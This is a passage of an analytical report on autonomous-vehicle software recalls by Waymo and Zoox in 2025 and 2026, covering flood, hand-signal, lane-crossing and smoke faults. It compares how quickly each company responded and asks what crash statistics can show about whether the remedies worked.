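Waymo's fastest response followed an incident on a flooded road. On 20 April 2026, an empty car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and carried on. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather limits to keep cars off fast roads when and where the flood risk was high. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall four days later.

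Traffic Technology Today reports that another empty Waymo had to be pulled from high water on 4 April, 16 days before the restriction, which makes the same-day response look less impressive. The recall filing doesn't mention the earlier event, perhaps because the road did not count as a higher-speed one. If Waymo had applied the restriction after that event, the car on 20 April might have avoided the flood.

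In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to submit an amended report describing the final remedy, which was still in development. The temporary restriction depends on Waymo predicting where water will collect. In a dry month, no vehicle would drive onto a flooded road even if those predictions were poor, so the restriction needs testing against recorded storms to see whether it would have closed the roads that later flooded.

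Recall 26E087, filed on the same day as the November freeway recall, covers a fault in how Waymo's cars respond to officers directing traffic by hand. On 8 May 2026 a Waymo car stopped at a junction when an officer signalled to it. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. The software had recognised the signal to stop but did not keep the car stopped once the officer was out of sight. Tiền Phong reports that this is the only collision Waymo has linked to the fault.

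Waymo began sending updates in mid-September. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms that it finished on 6 November, almost exactly six months after the crash. None of the accounts describes a restriction in the meantime, such as routing cars away from junctions where police were directing traffic.

One known crash is too few to give a useful rate to compare with the few weeks since the update, but this fault is specific enough to test directly. Engineers can rebuild the junction in simulation, hide the officer for two seconds or twenty, and check whether the car stays where it is. They also have to test for the opposite fault, in which the officer leaves while a lorry blocks the view and the car never moves because it never discards the last signal. Simulation can show how long the car waits, but not whether it will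 recognise an officer in unfamiliar clothing on a dark road.

### Zoox's lane crossings and heavy smoke

Zoox's December 2025 recall involved a much more frequent fault. On 26 August 2025 one of its cars made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposite lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) records that Zoox had found 62 unnecessary lane crossings near junctions by 5 December. The cars had mislabelled double-parked vehicles, reacted to unexpected route changes, and made clumsy attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. No collisions resulted.

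Zoox released a partial fix on 7 November and another on 19 December, three days after its Safety Committee decided on a recall. To its credit, the company published the number of crossings, 62, but it did not separate those before the November fix from those after it, which would have shown whether that fix helped.

A fix for a frequent fault is easier to test. Zoox's 62 crossings in 102 days average about 0.6 a day. Under the same assumptions as before, five days without a crossing would show some improvement, and 49 would show a tenfold improvement. Crossings at junctions in different places are also less likely to cluster than entries into a single work zone. Zoox could have established by February 2026 whether the December update had worked, but it submitted its filing three days after the update, too early to include the result.

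There is a faint sign that the fault did not return in force. Zoox numbered its next known recall 26-01, so it was apparently the company's first of 2026, and it concerned smoke. Isolated crossings could have continued without leading to another recall, though. (The December recall was number 25-04, which suggests that Zoox had three others in 2025.)

The smoke recall followed a single event on 20 June 2026, when an empty Zoox car drove into heavy smoke at a fire that nobody had yet cordoned off. It braked hard, steered away and stopped, then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox said it had found no other event of this kind. The Safety Committee decided on a recall on 7 July. Zoox then strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from active fires and released new software on 15 July. Counting events cannot show whether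 the update worked, because there was only one before it.

### How quickly the companies acted

The table counts days from the first event described in the filing or the press account of it. Containment means a measure that reduced exposure before the full remedy was ready.

| Recall | First event | Containment | Full software remedy | Known recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, school buses | 22 September 2025 | None described | Day 56 | Yes, though causes may differ |
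| Waymo, freeway construction | 11 April 2026 | Day 9, then again on day 38 | Day 79 | 11 entries in October and November |
| Waymo, flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | Same day | Still in development in May | Not established |
| Waymo, hand signals | 8 May 2026 | None described | Day 182 | None reported by late November |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes | 1 October 2026 at the earliest | Day 36, tightened by day 41 | None by 30 November | 3 entries after the first measure |
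| Zoox, lane crossings | 26 August 2025 | Partial software fix on day 73 | Day 115 | Not established |
| Zoox, heavy smoke | 20 June 2026 | Day 17 or later | Day 25 | Not established |

The companies contained a problem fastest when they could describe the dangerous condition simply. Waymo's staff could use a map to find fast roads at risk of flooding. A junction where a passing lorry might hide a police officer is much harder to mark in advance, which may explain why there was no interim measure in that case. This difficulty is a weaker explanation in the school bus case, because schools publish their hours.

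The date of a recall is a poor measure of how fast a company responds. Waymo had finished installing the school-bus fix 15 days before the Safety Board decided to recall the old software. In May 2025 it filed a recall over gates and chains, six months after it had released the corrected software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) limits that recall to software older than the release of 7 November 2024. In such cases the recall serves mainly as a public record, and by the time it appears the company may already have weeks of road data on the remedy, which it could easily include.

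### What crash comparisons can show

Waymo answers criticism of its recalls by pointing to its crash record. Rivers cites the company's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. In June, The American Bazaar (2026) reported an earlier version of the claim, a thirteenfold reduction (about 92%) in crashes causing serious injury over 170 million miles.

These figures measure what matters most to the public, how often people get hurt. If they are right, a city that replaced human-driven trips with Waymo trips on similar roads would expect fewer serious injuries, even with the recalls and the failures involving school buses and closed lanes.

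Both figures come from Waymo, however. The only independent check among these accounts is the Los Angeles Times' own analysis of federal data, reported in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but Waymo also had more cars on the road. The analysis compares Waymo with its own past, so it can't confirm a 95% advantage over human drivers. Federal crash reports don't include mileage, so the newspaper must have taken the miles from another source, quite possibly Waymo.

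A crash comparison is also very weak evidence of whether a particular remedy worked, because it combines many releases and every kind of road and counts only collisions. Waymo reported no collisions in the school-bus cases covered by its recall or in the eleven autumn freeway entries, so these events did not affect its crash record, which would look the same if the remedies had worked perfectly.

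The lack of collisions also does not show that entering a closed lane is nearly harmless. With no collisions in eleven entries, the chance of a collision per entry could still be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence. The true figure is probably far lower, since the cars can still detect people and brake, but eleven entries are too few to establish that. Entries at the same work zone provide even less evidence.

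One serious crash in a work zone would barely change Waymo's overall reduction in serious-injury crashes. Suppose Waymo's cars caused three such crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have caused 39 (invented counts that match the thirteenfold reduction). If a Waymo car then seriously injured a road worker, the reduction would fall from 92% to 90%. Waymo could still truthfully advertise that reduction, but road workers would have good reason to want the cars off the freeway.

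Counts of violations do not show whether Waymo was worse than the drivers around it, because these sources give no human rate for the same situations. Eleven entries into closed lanes were recorded, but people also drive into closed lanes, and none of the sources gives a figure for how often. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the filing does not include the numbers.

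The two kinds of evidence overlap most in the January 2026 crash near a Santa Monica school. In a crash comparison, it adds one injury to Waymo's total. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened a separate investigation of the crash, in which the agency can examine whether the car should have been driving more cautiously around children. Neither a falling crash rate nor a month without problems after the next update would answer that question.
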